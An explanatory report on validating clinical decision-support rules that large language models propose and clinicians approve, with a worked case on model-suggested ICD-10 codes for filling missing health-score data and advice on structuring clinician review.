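# Clinical rules proposed by large language models and approved by clinicians: how to validate them before use

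## What clinicians are asked to approve

A clinical rule is an explicit condition and result that software applies to patient data, such as "if this diagnosis code is present, count the patient as diabetic". Hospitals use these rules to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, offer standard groups of orders and find patients with a given disease. Clinical experts have traditionally written them by hand. Hospitals and researchers have begun to ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to suggest additions, which clinicians then accept or reject.

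A rule set is a collection of rules that serve one purpose. A rule extension is a term, code, condition, threshold, exception or order item added to an existing set. An extension that a language model has suggested but no clinician has approved is a proposal. Approval is a clinician's decision that the proposal may enter the rule set. Validation is all the evidence, including approval, that a rule does what it should on real patients.

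### Rules and rule sets

Clinicians see many of these rules in clinical decision support, software that gives them alerts, reminders, order sets or recommendations at the point of care. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic health records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety network. Most existing systems follow explicit rules, though some newer ones learn from data.

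An alert is the simplest example. The condition is that a doctor orders a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, and the result is a warning on the screen. An order set groups the orders usually needed in a clinical situation, such as caring for a patient who has just had a knee replacement (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*). The condition is the clinical situation, and the result is a list from which the doctor chooses.

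Many other rules depend on diagnosis codes. The World Health Organization publishes ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which gives each disease a short code (E11, for example, is type 2 diabetes). The United States records patients' diagnoses using its own more detailed edition, ICD-10-CM, which the CDC maintains. A code list is a rule that counts a patient as having a condition if any code on the list appears in the patient's record. *Computable phenotypes for research using real-world data* (Conte, Schlaeger and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used a list of ten ICD-10 codes to find people with sickle cell disease.

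A code list is also the simplest form of computable phenotype, a set of rules that identifies patients with a condition or trait from their electronic records. Other phenotypes draw on several kinds of data. The type 2 diabetes phenotype in Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, combines diagnosis codes with diabetes drugs and abnormal results for glucose or HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months).

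### Why rule sets need extending

Rules go out of date as medicine changes. Liu and colleagues note that new drugs arrive and old ones acquire new uses. Diseases also change names. In 2011 specialist societies introduced "granulomatosis with polyangiitis" as an alternative name for Wegener's granulomatosis, and a search for the older name alone will miss records that use only the newer one. Diagnosis codes change every year. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a trade association's notice, lists 190 new codes, 30 deletions and four revisions that take effect on 1 October 2026. The additions include codes for plantar fasciitis, a common cause of heel pain. A rule that relies on last year's codes will miss patients whose doctors use the new ones.

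Other gaps exist from the start because the experts who wrote the list did not think of every code or wording. *Phecoder* (Bennett, Tomasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three hand-made code lists for suicide attempt. Measured against a structured survey of the same people, the lists found between 30.7% and 56.3% of those who had attempted suicide.

Finding and filling such gaps takes clinical knowledge, and the people who have it are busy. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) studied rules for triaging COVID-19 patients in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*. They point out that developers need clinicians at every stage of building a rule set, usually over several rounds, but that a clinician's first duty is to patients. Maintaining the rules also takes clinicians' time. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Liu and colleagues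 work, has 1,496 order sets. If a physician needed one hour to review each (an invented figure), reviewing them all once would take about 37 working weeks of 40 hours. Even the most advanced institutions report difficulty keeping their order sets and rules current, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*.

Liu and colleagues point out that an expert who reads a long order set may well notice a wrong item but has much more trouble noticing a missing one. This helps explain the interest in language models, which can suggest the missing items. The expert's work then shifts, in their words, from "manual discovery to efficient validation". By validation they mean the expert's review of each suggestion, which is approval and leaves most of validation still to do.

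### From proposal to running software

The workflow has four steps:

1. Staff give the model the existing rules and an instruction that explains their purpose and the kind of addition wanted.
2. The model returns a list of proposals, which may be much longer than the original rule set.
3. Clinicians read the proposals and approve or reject each one, sometimes after amending it.
4. Programmers add the approved extensions to the rule set, and ordinary software runs it on patients' records. The model has no part in this step, so the same record always produces the same result.

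The model does not need to see any patient's record. In *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026) used the workflow to fill gaps in health data and sent the model only the structure of their rules.

Hospitals can also have a language model advise on one patient at a time. Clinicians can't review this advice in advance, as they can with rules, because the model writes it during the visit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on such a system in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 encounters, the model's advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes.

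Because a rule is written out in full, clinicians can read it and programmers can run it on old records before it is used on patients. But a faulty rule, once approved, affects every patient who matches it for as long as it stays in use, whereas a clinician who gives one patient bad advice may do better with the next.

An error in British general-practice software suggests how many patients a faulty clinical rule could affect, although no language model was involved. The software used QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. The UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), found that mistakes in mapping codes had given some patients scores that were too high or too low. The software's supplier said that 260,000 to 270,000 patients in about 2,600 practices were affected, with errors going back as far as 2009 (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to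 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). Most of the changes in score were too small to alter treatment, and the MHRA judged the overall risk to be low, but family doctors still had to review the affected patients' records.

### Kinds of extension

Extensions range from a one-word synonym to a new condition for treatment, and the harm from a wrong one varies as widely. In the table below, the exception comes from Conte and colleagues, the order item from Liu and colleagues, and the codes from the 2027 US code set. The other examples are invented.

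| Kind of extension | Example | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Add "high blood sugar" to a text search for diabetes | Count people as diabetic whose sugar rose only briefly, for instance during steroid treatment |
| Code | Add Z68.18 (adult body mass index of 18.4 or less) to a list for underweight | With the neighbouring code Z68.19 (18.5 to 19.9) instead, count adults of normal weight as underweight |
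| Threshold | Lower the level at which a high-potassium alert appears from 6.0 to 5.5 mmol/L | Bury the urgent warnings among many minor ones |
| Exception | Ignore intravenous lidocaine given by an anaesthetist when searching for new heart-rhythm disorders | Hide true cases |
| Order item | Add apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, to the order set for knee replacement | Make it easy to order the drug for a patient who is likely to bleed |
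| Treatment condition | Recommend a clot-preventing drug to patients with an irregular heartbeat above a certain stroke-risk score | Lead doctors to treat people for whom the danger of bleeding outweighs the benefit |

The harm a wrong rule can do depends largely on what stands between the rule and the patient. A wrong synonym in a research count distorts a statistic. A wrong order item reaches a patient only if a doctor selects it, whereas a treatment recommendation appears just as the doctor is deciding and carries the hospital's authority. A wrong exception is harder to notice than a false alert, which doctors complain about, because it stops an alert from appearing and doctors don't know they missed it.

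The kind of extension is only a rough guide, however, since a rule with serious consequences may depend on a simple list. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions that included both false alerts and missed ones. A common cause was a list of medication routes that wrongly included some that do not carry a drug into the bloodstream.

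The number of patients also matters, and a few added codes can change it greatly. Bennett and colleagues used text-embedding models to rank codes by how close their descriptions were in meaning to the name of a disease. One clinician judged the results for six psychiatric conditions. The expanded lists raised the number of potential cases in a large database of US veterans by a median of 200%, and by 2,000% for eating disorders. The potential cases were people with a matching code, and nobody checked how many of them had the disease.

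### Four questions for validation

Validation has to establish whether a proposed rule is clinically relevant, whether its logic is correct, whether it gives correct results for real patients, and whether using it helps or harms them. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

Clinicians can judge relevance largely by reading. They know whether apixaban belongs among the drugs for a patient who has had a knee replacement. They also know that diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance, does not belong on a list for people with high blood sugar, even though a search for "diabetes" will find it.

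A rule's logic needs its own check because the software may carry out something different from what the clinician approved. Yan and colleagues had language models turn written phenotype definitions into database queries. For one stage of acute kidney injury, the definition required creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to have risen to more than three times its usual level, but the model wrote "three times or more". In a query for autoimmune disease, a model accepted a single diagnosis or laboratory result where the definition required repeated diagnoses over time. Both queries look reasonable to a reader who doesn't have the definition at hand.

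A relevant and correctly written rule can still be wrong about patients. Conte and colleagues describe a trial in intensive care whose safety board wanted to know when patients developed a new arrhythmia, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The investigators wrote a rule that looked for either of two signs: a procedure to restore normal rhythm, or a new order for a drug against arrhythmia. They then compared its output with the records of a sample of patients, of whom 9% had a new arrhythmia. The rule found 42% of the affected patients and correctly passed over 76% of the others. For 1,000 patients, those percentages give the following counts:

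| | New arrhythmia | No new arrhythmia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the patient | 38 | 218 | 256 |
| Rule does not flag the patient | 52 | 692 | 744 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Two measures summarise such a table. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule flags, here 38 of 90, or 42%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 38 of 256, or about 15%, which is close to the one in six that Conte and colleagues report. Adding codes or terms to a rule cannot lower its sensitivity, but it often lowers positive predictive value by flagging more patients who don't have the condition.

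Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If half of the 1,000 patients had a new arrhythmia and the rule had the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 210 people correctly and 120 wrongly, for a positive predictive value of 64%. A figure from one hospital or clinic may therefore not hold in another.

The investigators read the records to find out why the rule had raised false flags. Anaesthetists were giving lidocaine, which also treats arrhythmia, to dull the pain of injecting an anaesthetic. Patients taking oral amiodarone were often preparing for surgery and had had no arrhythmia. The team decided that the rule performed unacceptably and rewrote it.

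Whether a rule helps also depends on what people do with its output. According to PSNet, excessive or poorly targeted warnings lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to them. If the arrhythmia rule had been a bedside alert, clinicians would have received 218 false warnings along with 38 correct ones. Even a rule with few false alarms may only flag what doctors already know, or prompt a treatment that doesn't help the patient. To find out whether a rule helps, someone has to compare care with and without it.

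Clinicians who approve a rule by reading it are mainly judging whether it is relevant. With careful reading, they may also catch a wrong threshold if the rule is set out legibly next to its definition. But they cannot learn from the rule how often anaesthetists in their hospital use lidocaine for pain, or how a tired colleague will respond to the fortieth warning of the day.

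## A worked case: model-suggested diagnosis codes for missing health data

In a June 2026 study in *JAMIA Open*, Lotspeich and colleagues took the workflow from the first prompt to the records of 1,000 patients. Most of the researchers work at Wake Forest University, whose affiliated hospital system wants to add a score of general health to its electronic records. Hardly any patients have had all the tests that go into the score. The researchers already had a list of diagnoses that could stand in for missing results, so they asked a language model to lengthen it, and two clinicians reviewed the proposed additions.

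Research staff had earlier read the charts of 100 of the same patients using the original list, so the researchers could compare the software with people doing the same job. Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues posted an earlier version of the study in October 2025, *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, which used a different run of the model. Clinicians approved the codes from both runs, yet the two approved lists gave quite different results.

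### The index and the roadmap

The score is the allostatic load index, which measures the wear and tear that long-term stress leaves on the body. It uses ten measurements, each classed as healthy or unhealthy by a fixed threshold. Seeman and colleagues (2001) defined the index as the number of unhealthy measurements. That works in a research project where everyone has every test, but in hospital records it would treat each missing test as a healthy result. Lotspeich, Kedar and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, therefore divided the number of unhealthy measurements by the number available. A patient with six results, two of them unhealthy, scores 2/6, or 0.33.

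The 1,000 patients were adults aged 18 to 65 who first visited one of the system's primary care clinics between March 2018 and March 2020. The typical patient had six of the ten measurements. Everyone had a blood pressure reading and all but two had a body mass index, but more than 95% had no result for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, or for homocysteine, an amino acid linked to heart disease. Doctors usually order these tests when they suspect a problem, so patients without a result probably differ from patients with one. Estimating the missing values statistically from the values present is therefore risky, and the researchers preferred to rely on clinical knowledge.

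Their clinical experts wrote what they called a roadmap, a table of 20 search terms for diagnoses that suggest an unhealthy result:

| Measurement | Counts as unhealthy | Diagnoses in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Above 140 mmHg | Hypertension |
| Diastolic blood pressure | Above 90 mmHg | Hypertension |
| Body mass index | Above 30 | Obesity; morbid obesity; grade I, II or III obesity |
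| Triglycerides | 150 mg/dL or more | Hypertriglyceridemia |
| Total cholesterol | 200 mg/dL or more | Hypercholesterolemia |
| C-reactive protein | 10 mg/L or more | Sepsis; infection; auto-immune inflammatory syndrome |
| HbA1c | 6.5% or more | Diabetes; impaired glycemic control |
| Serum albumin | 3.5 g/dL or more (as printed) | None |
| Creatinine clearance | Below 110 mL/min (men) or 100 (women) | Renal failure; insufficiency; acute kidney injury; chronic renal failure |
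| Homocysteine | Above 50 µmol/L | Hyperhomocysteinemia; vitamin deficiency |

If a patient has no HbA1c result but has a diagnosis of diabetes, the rule treats the missing result as 6.5% or more and counts it as unhealthy. If the patient has neither diagnosis on the HbA1c row, the value stays missing. The experts listed no diagnoses that would indicate a healthy result, so the roadmap can fill in missing values only as unhealthy.

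The albumin threshold appears to be reversed by a misprint, since doctors normally worry when albumin is low. It appears the same way in all the team's papers. It is unclear whether the software also had it reversed, but a reader who checks only the diagnoses in the right-hand column would not notice the problem.

### Reading the charts of 100 patients

Four clinical research technicians applied the roadmap by hand between February and July 2024. They had research experience and knew Epic, the hospital's record software. *Overcoming Data Challenges to Measure Whole-Person Health in Electronic Health Records* (Lotspeich, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) lists the five findings a reviewer could record. If the extracted data contained a value, the reviewer recorded whether the chart had the same value, a different value or none. If the value was missing, the reviewer recorded whether they found one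 of the roadmap's diagnoses. The work covered 11,472 data points and took 100 hours.

All four reviewers began with the same four patients so that the researchers could measure how well they agreed. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.90 for laboratory results and 0.81 for vital signs such as blood pressure. Four patients is a small sample, even though each can have hundreds of data points. High agreement also shows only that the reviewers followed the protocol in the same way, and the protocol itself could be mistaken.

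The researchers chose 52 of the 100 patients in equal numbers from four groups, defined by whether the patient had been to hospital or an emergency department and whether the index was high or low. The other 48 were the patients whose use of hospital care a statistical model had predicted least accurately. The sample was therefore not random, and half of it had been to hospital or an emergency department, against 32% of the full 1,000. Lotspeich and colleagues argue that the 100 should still represent the others in how much data was missing and how much the roadmap could recover. The typical patient did lack four measurements both among the 100 and among the others, but people who go to hospital also tend to accumulate diagnoses, which would give the roadmap more information to use.

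Using the charts, the reviewers confirmed nearly all the healthy and unhealthy classifications in the extracted data. They also found a fault in the extraction program, which required vital signs for every visit. For visits without any, such as a physiotherapy appointment where nobody took them, the program copied readings from another visit. In the first 52 patients, the reviewers could not find 31% of the extracted vital signs in the charts.

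Lotspeich and colleagues first reported that the reviewers recovered 21% of missing components. For the 2026 study, they excluded cases in which a reviewer had ignored the roadmap and entered a real value from outside the study period, which reduced the recovered values to 45 of 413, or 11%. They describe the change as slight, but their earlier count for the first 52 patients alone was 48 of 177.

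The abstract of the 2026 article gives yet another total, 49 (12%), which matches the sum of the counts for individual measurements: 24 for homocysteine, ten for C-reactive protein, nine for creatinine clearance, three for albumin, and one each for cholesterol, HbA1c and triglycerides. The total of 45 counts the values that the reviewers presumed unhealthy. The article does not explain the difference, but the extra four may be actual results in the healthy range. The reviewers must have found some results directly, because the roadmap has no diagnoses for albumin, and Lotspeich and colleagues suspect that the charts held laboratory values from previous providers.

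### Twenty chats and two clinicians

To apply the roadmap to everyone, the researchers wrote a program that compares the roadmap's terms with the official descriptions of ICD-10 codes. A code matches a term if the code's description contains every word of the term. The 20 original terms matched 1,234 codes, of which 211 appeared in the records of the 1,000 patients.

The program applies the terms more literally than the reviewers did. The experts wrote "infection" for people who would read the rest of the chart and decide whether a particular infection mattered. The program counts any infection, from a cold to sepsis, which causes inflammation throughout the body.

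For the extensions, Lotspeich and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, because they could use it for free from the statistical language R. They wrote two prompts, both asking for the most exhaustive list possible of terms for searching ICD-10 descriptions, without acronyms. One gave the model only the name of each measurement and whether high or low values were unhealthy. The other also told it to include the clinicians' original terms, which served as examples.

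The researchers ran each prompt in 20 new chats so that earlier lists could not influence later ones. They used the model's default settings, which allow its answers to vary between chats. They then pooled every term that appeared in any of the 20 lists. After about ten chats, further lists added few new codes.

They call this a form of self-consistency, which usually means asking a model the same question many times and keeping the answer on which most attempts agree. Pooling instead gives a term proposed once in 20 chats the same standing as one proposed every time. This is a reasonable way to look for omissions, but it produces a long list and leaves all the sorting to the clinicians. It also discards how often each term was proposed, a readily available clue to which proposals deserve the most suspicion.

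Without examples, the model proposed 393 terms, which matched 12,151 codes, 782 of which appeared in the sample. With examples, it proposed 277 terms, which matched 5,661 codes, 514 of which appeared in the sample. The researchers expected the list made with examples to be more relevant and sent only that list for review.

Two clinicians independently judged the 514 codes. A code was kept if at least one of them endorsed it, which left 421 (82%). Lotspeich and colleagues do not report how many codes both endorsed, so the effect of requiring two endorsements is unknown. Nobody reviewed the other 5,147 codes, because no patient in the sample had them. This saved the clinicians a great deal of work and lost nothing for these 1,000 patients. But at another hospital, the approved list would lack any relevant diagnosis that none of them had.

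The 82% also doesn't measure how often the reviewers approved the model's new codes, because the prompt told the model to repeat the original terms. If the 514 codes included all 211 that those terms matched, only 303 were new. The clinicians rejected 93 codes, including some old ones. If all 93 had been new, the acceptance rate for new codes would have been 210 of 303, or 69%. The true rate is somewhere between 69% and 100%.

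The clinicians' rejections are the best evidence that the review helped. They removed pulmonary hypertension, a disease of the arteries in the lungs, which the model had added. They also found errors in the experts' own roadmap. The term "diabetes" had matched diabetes insipidus, and other terms had matched codes for a family history of a disease rather than the disease itself. An expert who reads only the word "diabetes" in a table has no reason to object. The clinicians noticed these errors when they saw the codes that the software had matched.

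Some rejections, however, made no difference to the results. Pulmonary hypertension, for example, would presumably have been used to fill in a missing blood pressure value, but nobody in the sample was missing one. Dozens of codes for high blood pressure changed no values, while a few codes for common infections could change hundreds. The share of codes approved is therefore a poor guide to how the approved codes will affect the data.

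### What the rules filled in

Lotspeich and colleagues applied each list to the 100 patients whose charts the reviewers had read. The original roadmap filled 51 of the 413 missing values (12%), slightly more than the 45 filled by chart review. The model's list without examples filled 89 (22%), and its list with examples filled 83 (20%). The approved list filled 73 (18%), ten fewer than the list with examples, because the clinicians had removed 18% of the codes.

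The researchers then ran the approved list on all 1,000 patients. It filled 789 of 4,009 missing values (20%). Of these, 581 were for C-reactive protein and 135 for homocysteine. The other 73 were for creatinine clearance, HbA1c, cholesterol and triglycerides. The typical patient went from six available measurements to seven, and the median index rose from 0.33 to 0.40.

Lotspeich and colleagues argue for the method partly because it saves labor. Four people had spent 100 hours reviewing 100 of the 1,000 patients, so the full sample would have taken 1,000 hours at the same rate. The program takes no more work to run on 1,000 patients than on 100, and the hospital can build it into its record system with ordinary database code. The researchers see the approved list as a balance between the short original roadmap and the model's unfiltered lists. They conclude that such programs can recover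 missing data "with similar accuracy to chart reviews".

### An earlier run and a different list

The October 2025 preprint used the same patients, chart reviews, original roadmap and model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also kept the same approval rule, which retained a code if at least one of two clinicians endorsed it. But the researchers asked for all 20 lists in a single request, and they asked for search terms for "ICD" descriptions without specifying ICD-10. The table compares the model's lists with the clinicians' examples.

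| | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms the model proposed | 950 | 277 |
| Matching ICD-10 codes | 1,853 | 5,661 |
| Matching codes in the sample | 275 | 514 |
| Codes approved | 243 (88%) | 421 (82%) |
| Values the approved list filled in 100 patients, of 413 missing | 45 | 73 |
| Values it filled in 1,000 patients, of 4,009 missing | 531 | 789 |
| C-reactive protein values among these | 327 | 581 |
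| All other values among these | 204 | 208 |
| Median index afterwards | 0.375 | 0.40 |

The list made without examples changed far more. It matched 118 codes in the sample and filled 3 of the 413 missing values in October, but matched 782 codes and filled 89 values in June.

Lotspeich and colleagues point out that more than six months passed between the runs, so they cannot tell how much of the change came from the prompts and how much from the model. Chance may also have contributed, since the model's answers vary even with the same prompt. Someone would have to run both sets of prompts several times on the same version of the model to separate these causes.

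The October terms matched about two codes each on average, and the June terms about 20. The later terms must have been broader, or closer to the wording of ICD-10. When a rule accepts every code containing a term, a single broad term can add many codes, even though it can look harmless in a list.

Clinicians approved both lists at similar rates, 88% and 82%, but the June list filled 62% more values than the October list in the same 100 patients. A hospital relying on clinicians' approval could not have predicted this difference from the rates. In October, the review made the rules stricter overall. The approved list filled 45 values, compared with 51 for the original roadmap, because the clinicians had removed some of the infections that the word "infection" matched. In June, the approved list filled 22 more values than the original.

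Almost all of the difference is in C-reactive protein. Across the 1,000 patients, the June list filled 254 more C-reactive protein values than the October list, but only four more values for all other measurements combined. For homocysteine, the June list filled 133 values and the October list filled 135. The model's contribution was fairly stable where the diagnoses were specific, and unstable for the one measurement that many illnesses can raise. Clinicians who judge codes one at a time may approve each for a sensible reason and still end up with a list that covers most of the patients.

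### Filled values and correct values

The claim of similar accuracy rests mainly on how many values each method filled, but two methods can fill the same number of values without filling the same ones. In the October version, the software, using the approved list, and the chart reviewers each filled 45 values. C-reactive protein accounted for 28 of the software's values but only ten of the reviewers', so the software filled at least 18 values that the reviewers had left missing. It also missed many of the homocysteine and creatinine values that the reviewers had found.

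The researchers did not compare the filled values with laboratory results. These patients had none to compare, but the researchers could have tried the same rules on patients whose HbA1c or cholesterol was on record. The study shows that the approved list makes the data more complete, but not how many of the 789 new values are right.

The rise in the median index doesn't help to answer that, because the rule can't lower any patient's index. Suppose a patient has *m* measurements, *u* of them unhealthy, and the rule fills in *k* more as unhealthy. The index goes from *u*/*m* to (*u* + *k*)/(*m* + *k*). For example, an invented patient has two unhealthy results out of six and is missing a C-reactive protein result. If the rule fills it in, the index rises from 0.33 to 3/7, or 0.43. If the patient's C-reactive protein was actually normal, the index should have fallen to 2/7, or 0.29. A list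 of irrelevant diagnoses would also have raised the median.

C-reactive protein gives the most reason for doubt. In the 100 patients, the reviewers recovered ten values. In the June study, the original roadmap and the three lists built with the model each filled between 38 and 72. Lotspeich and colleagues do not report a separate count for the approved list, but it filled at least 28 more than the reviewers did. In the full sample, the approved list filled about as many values other than C-reactive protein as the October list. If the same was true in the 100 patients, it probably filled a number of C-reactive protein values in the mid-fifties.

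The researchers attribute the disagreement to clinical interpretation. For example, the software counted a urinary tract infection that a reviewer had seen and judged irrelevant. The researchers report that the approved list excludes such diagnoses. The list still filled 61% of the missing C-reactive protein values in the full sample, so most patients who had never been tested had at least one diagnosis that a clinician had accepted as a sign of inflammation.

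The reviewers may have been too strict. Lotspeich and colleagues call the chart reviews an "alloyed" gold standard, more accurate than the extracted data but still imperfect. Patients who did have the tests provide a little evidence. *Predicting Hospitalization from a Whole-Person Health Score with Incomplete Electronic Health Records* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) reports measurements from a sample of 1,000 drawn from the same study. Seven patients had a C-reactive protein result, with a median of 2.8 mg/L, well under the threshold of 10. Seven is very few, and neither paper explains why the June article implies 45 such patients. But doctors tend to order the test when they suspect inflammation. If at least half of the patients they tested had normal results, it is hard to believe that 61% of the untested ones had abnormal results.

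Timing is also a problem, because the rule counts a diagnosis from any point in the two-year study period and treats the measurement as unhealthy for the whole period. C-reactive protein, for instance, rises within hours of an infection and usually returns to normal within a week or two of recovery. Lotspeich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest accepting only diagnoses made close to the visit at which the value is missing, for example within six months. They also suggest looking for signs that the patient has since improved, such as regular use of a medicine, since a person with diabetes who takes effective treatment may well have an HbA1c below 6.5%.

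Homocysteine raises a different problem, because the reviewers and the software rely on the same assumption. The roadmap takes a vitamin deficiency as a sign that homocysteine exceeds 50 µmol/L, several times the usual level. Of the nine patients with a result in the sample that Weavil and colleagues used, three quarters had 12.8 or less. The matching rule weakens the assumption further, because "vitamin D deficiency" contains both of the required words, but the vitamins that mainly control homocysteine are B6, B12 and folate. Unless the clinicians removed that common diagnosis, the software will have used it to fill many of the 135 values. Chart review cannot expose this kind of error, because reviewers and software that both follow the roadmap will agree even if it is wrong.

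The researchers' strongest evidence comes from a statistical model they had already used to estimate, from the index and age, how likely patients were to visit a hospital or emergency department. In the extracted data, each additional 0.1 on the index went with 10% higher odds of such a visit (95% confidence interval 3% to 18%). When they took account of the chart reviews, the figure was 12% (9% to 15%). They then refitted the model with the approved list's values for all 1,000 patients. In both versions of the study, the new estimates were close to those from chart review, and in October the researchers noted that they were closer than the estimates from the extracted data alone.

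This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the index to study whole populations, since the filled values did not distort the main finding. It is a weak test of the values themselves, because the two figures being compared, 10% and 12%, were close to begin with, and the interval around 10% includes 12%. The test is also partly circular, because the roadmap turns diagnoses into unhealthy values, and Lotspeich and colleagues noted in their chart-review study that patients who seek care more often may have more diagnoses. For example, a patient who enters hospital with sepsis leaves with a code that raises the index, and a high index then appears to go with hospital visits.

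Weavil and colleagues show that such a comparison may reveal little. They used the index, with age and sex, to predict which patients would be admitted to hospital, and tried several ways of handling missing values. Treating every missing value as healthy gave a median index of 0.2, while treating every one as unhealthy gave 0.6. They scored the predictions by the chance that a patient who was admitted received a higher predicted risk than one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main regression model scored 0.63 to 0.64 with every method, including these two extreme assumptions, which cannot both be right about the same patients.

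## Setting up the clinicians' review

The value of a clinician's approval depends on choices the project team makes before the review starts. The team decides what to record about each proposal, which proposals to send for review, who reviews them, what the reviewers see, what questions they answer, and how many of them must agree. Few researchers have compared ways of making these choices, so the support for any one option comes largely from single studies and simple arithmetic.

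### Recording where each proposal came from

The team should open a record for each proposal as soon as the model returns it. The record holds the date, the exact model version, the full prompt, any source the model cited and the number of runs that produced the proposal. If an approved rule later turns out to be wrong, the team can find every other proposal that came from the same prompt and model.

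The date matters because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. In *RASC+*, Mukherjee (2026) used GPT-5 through a cloud service to select clinical codes, and lists version changes among the factors the experiment could not control. Without such records, a team may be unable to tell whether a new prompt or a changed model altered its list, as happened to Lotspeich and colleagues.

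A rule that the model proposed in only a few runs warrants a closer look. Repetition across many runs is not a reason to approve a rule, though, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Cited sources need a separate check, probably by someone other than the reviewing clinicians. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* had physicians assess answers to complex medical dilemmas and found no correlation between their satisfaction with an answer and the quality of its citations. It concludes that physicians should not serve as the gatekeepers for such information. A medical librarian or pharmacist could look up each source before the review and note whether it exists and supports the proposal.

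Software can record other kinds of origin automatically. Mukherjee's program recorded whether each code came from a published list for a similar condition, a neighbouring place in the coding system, or a text search of code descriptions. A reviewer might reasonably be more suspicious of a code that came up only because it sits next to another one.

### Sorting proposals before review

Software and other staff should first remove whatever doesn't need a clinician's judgement. A program can delete codes that don't exist, which are common when a model writes codes from memory. It can also delete proposals that repeat what the rule set already contains, and merge differently worded proposals that match exactly the same codes.

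Reusing codes that other clinicians have already approved also reduces the reviewers' work. Aslam, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *An automation framework for clinical codelist development validated with UK data*, describe how they did this for DynAIRx, a British project to help family doctors and pharmacists find patients who need a better combination of medicines. The project needed code lists for about 214 conditions in SNOMED CT, a coding system far more detailed than ICD-10. They did not use a language model, but their method would work equally well on a model's proposals.

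The team began with two existing collections of lists. A clinical pharmacist reviewed the names of the conditions, without looking at codes, and marked each one to keep, split or merge with another. Software then drafted a list for each condition and compared it with CALIBER, a British library of published code lists. The software accepted any code that CALIBER had for the same condition and left the rest for clinicians. Many conditions had no codes left to review, but CALIBER had only 36% of the drafted codes for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery, and none for chronic tinnitus.

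Aslam and colleagues report in one passage that this settled more than 80% of the codes and in another that it settled more than 90%. They also give the total as both 14,000 and 9,500. They put the clinicians' time at seven to nine hours, but that figure is the combined length of the sessions, and four clinicians took part in each of the four one-hour code-review meetings. If all four stayed throughout, the work took 19 to 21 hours of clinicians' time, which is still little for so many conditions.

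Four hours may have been too little time. The meetings covered 111 lists, and the clinicians reviewed all of the roughly 1,170 codes that the paper counts as new to CALIBER. If they did so in those four hours, they got through about five codes a minute. At that pace they could notice a code that plainly didn't belong, but would have had little time to discuss a doubtful one.

The project also had rules about which lists could skip review. At least two clinicians had to look at a list if it was:

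- part of an approved list, and no clinician had reviewed that part separately;
- a combination of approved lists that no clinician had reviewed together;
- for a condition with no published, clinically reviewed list;
- partly made up of codes for test results (if nothing else applied, they reviewed only those codes).

These rules allow for a code being right in one list and wrong in another. But they still depend on the published lists being good, and there is reason to doubt that. Kelly, MacRae and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Primary Care Diagnostic Codes Used to Define Health Conditions*, compared 45 lists for eight common conditions. The lists came from Health Data Research UK's phenotype library, which Aslam and colleagues identify with CALIBER.

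The eight asthma lists ranged from 39 to 247 codes. No code appeared in all eight lists for high blood pressure. The researchers judged 10% of the codes to be unrelated to the condition or too vague to establish it. For example, one asthma list included "cardiac asthma", breathlessness caused by heart failure. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.51 for the depression lists and below 0.25 for every other condition.

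Kelly and colleagues point out that lists may differ for good reasons, because researchers made them for different purposes. A team that settles codes automatically should choose a list made for a purpose like its own and record which list it used for each code. For a rule that affects treatment, clinicians should probably review every code anyway.

### Using a model as a judge

The team can also ask a language model to rate the proposals (known as LLM-as-a-judge). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used such judges, though few of the judges rated anything like a clinical rule. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compares, the judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In ten studies that corrected for chance agreement, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

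Results were worse on some of the tasks closest to reviewing codes. The 66% came from a study in which GPT-5.2 judged whether a biomedical term had been matched to the correct entry in a standard vocabulary, or to one that was too broad, too narrow or unrelated. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6's checks of medical concepts had a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Judges of ICD-10-CM coding confused long-standing diagnoses with newly inferred ones and mishandled past conditions. These errors made the coding models look better than they were.

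Li and colleagues also warn that a judge from the same family as the model it rates may miss the same errors. Judges tend to rate fluent writing as sound even when its content is not, and small changes in a prompt can make their ratings stricter or more lenient. A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on the human standard used. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

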